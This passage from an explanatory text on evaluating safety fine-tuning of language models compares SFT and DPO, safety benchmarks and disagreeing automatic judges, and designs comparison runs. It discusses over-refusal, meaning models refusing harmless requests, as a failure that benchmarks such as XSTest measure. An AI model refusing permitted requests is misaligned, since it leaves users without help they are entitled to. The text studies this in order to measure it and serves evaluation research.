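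Small samples can also mislead. With 100 independent answers from each model, the fall in unsafe answers from 20% to 10% is twice its standard error of 5 percentage points, so it is borderline evidence of any improvement. The 29-point fall in safe answers is more than four times its standard error. Sampling one answer to each of many questions is better than sampling many answers to a few, because answers to the same question tend to be alike.

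### Test sets and judges

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure harmful answers with collections such as SORRY-Bench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, HEx-PHI, Do-Not-Answer and Salad-Bench. They measure over-refusal with XSTest, OR-Bench and the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. Most of these collections date from 2023 or 2024, and newer models may have been trained on them. Some of the studies discussed earlier also trained on prompts from SORRY-Bench, HEx-PHI or XSTest, and a model's score on prompts it was trained on is weak evidence of how it will respond to new ones.

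These collections mostly test whether a model helps with a request or declines it, so they would miss a failure on the painkiller question, a harmless question that the model should answer. For minimal pairs, the developer needs new questions on the same subject and a judge that checks for the specific fault. Some questions should include how much the user drinks and others should omit it, because the warning matters in both cases.

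The choice of judge can change the result. Deng and colleagues, in the work on reward modelling, scored the same models with two automatic judges, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge. The table gives the share of answers that each judge rated unsafe:

| Model and test set | Llama Guard 2 | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B before training, Salad-Bench | 35.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama2-7B before training, Do-Not-Answer | 31.9% | 22.2% |
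| Llama2-13B after SFT, Do-Not-Answer | 20.9% | 11.8% |
| Llama2-13B after DPO, Do-Not-Answer | 24.2% | 10.2% |

Neither judge was consistently stricter. On the larger model, they disagreed about whether SFT or DPO led to fewer unsafe answers. A developer should use the same judge before and after training, and have people check a sample of its labels without knowing which model wrote each answer.

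The same researchers also had GPT-4o sort answers to XSTest into full refusals, partial refusals and full compliance, separately for safe and unsafe prompts. Unlike a single rate of unsafe answers, this breakdown reveals over-refusal, but answers that ramble or omit a warning would need another category.

### Comparison runs that isolate the cause

If safe answers have become rarer, the developer still doesn't know whether shared wording is to blame. Long preferred answers, poor edits, a high learning rate or other pairs in the dataset could all have similar effects. Three comparison runs can narrow this down:

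| Comparison run | What changes | Result that would fit the theory |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred answers | No answer is pushed down | Safe answers stay common |
| DPO on freely rewritten pairs | The two answers share much less wording | Safe answers stay more common at the same margin |
| DPO with the edit moved to the end | No shared words follow the edit | The formerly shared ending loses less probability |

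An SFT-only run shows whether the contrast with rejected answers causes the suppression, but not whether similar wording matters. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses SFT on small corrections and points out that DPO would also lower the probability of the original text, but does not compare the two. Where researchers have compared SFT and DPO on ordinary safety data, the results depend on the model, so one comparison on one model is not enough to choose between them. In the reward-modelling study, averaged over three test sets and two judges, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers 22.4% of the time after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while Llama2-13B gave them 25.0% of the time after SFT and 25.7% after DPO.

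Sampled answers should also be the main measure for the SFT run. SFT on the safe painkiller answer can make the unsafe one more likely too, so a higher log-probability for the safe answer would prove little.

The **free rewriting** run keeps the prompts and the safety difference but has a model write the two answers in different words. The new answers should match the old ones in length and quality, or the comparison will measure those differences instead. In maths, coding, science and tool-use tasks, Deshmukh and colleagues found that larger edits steadily worsened the balance between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Their measure of retained ability fell from 0.916 with minimal corrections to 0.744 with reference solutions that did not build on the model's attempt.

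That supports using small edits, but their loss contrasts only the words that differ and includes SFT on the model's own correct answers. It doesn't show what happens when DPO also lowers the probability of the shared words. In the therapy study, which used ordinary DPO, free rewriting caused about as much repetition as minimal edits.

Moving the warning to the end of both painkiller answers is the cleanest comparison, because the order changes while the words, advice and length stay almost the same. The judge must accept a warning anywhere in the answer, or it will score a change of order as a change in safety.

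The DPO runs should use the same starting model, learning rate and number of pairs, and the developer should repeat each run several times. It is better to compare checkpoints with the same average margin than checkpoints after the same number of steps, because one set of pairs may widen the margin faster and so push both answers down further. If the dosing sentence loses as much probability when the edit is at the end as it did when the edit came earlier, the conflict over words after the edit can't be the main cause. The developer should then check the other pairs in the batch and drift in the shared opening.
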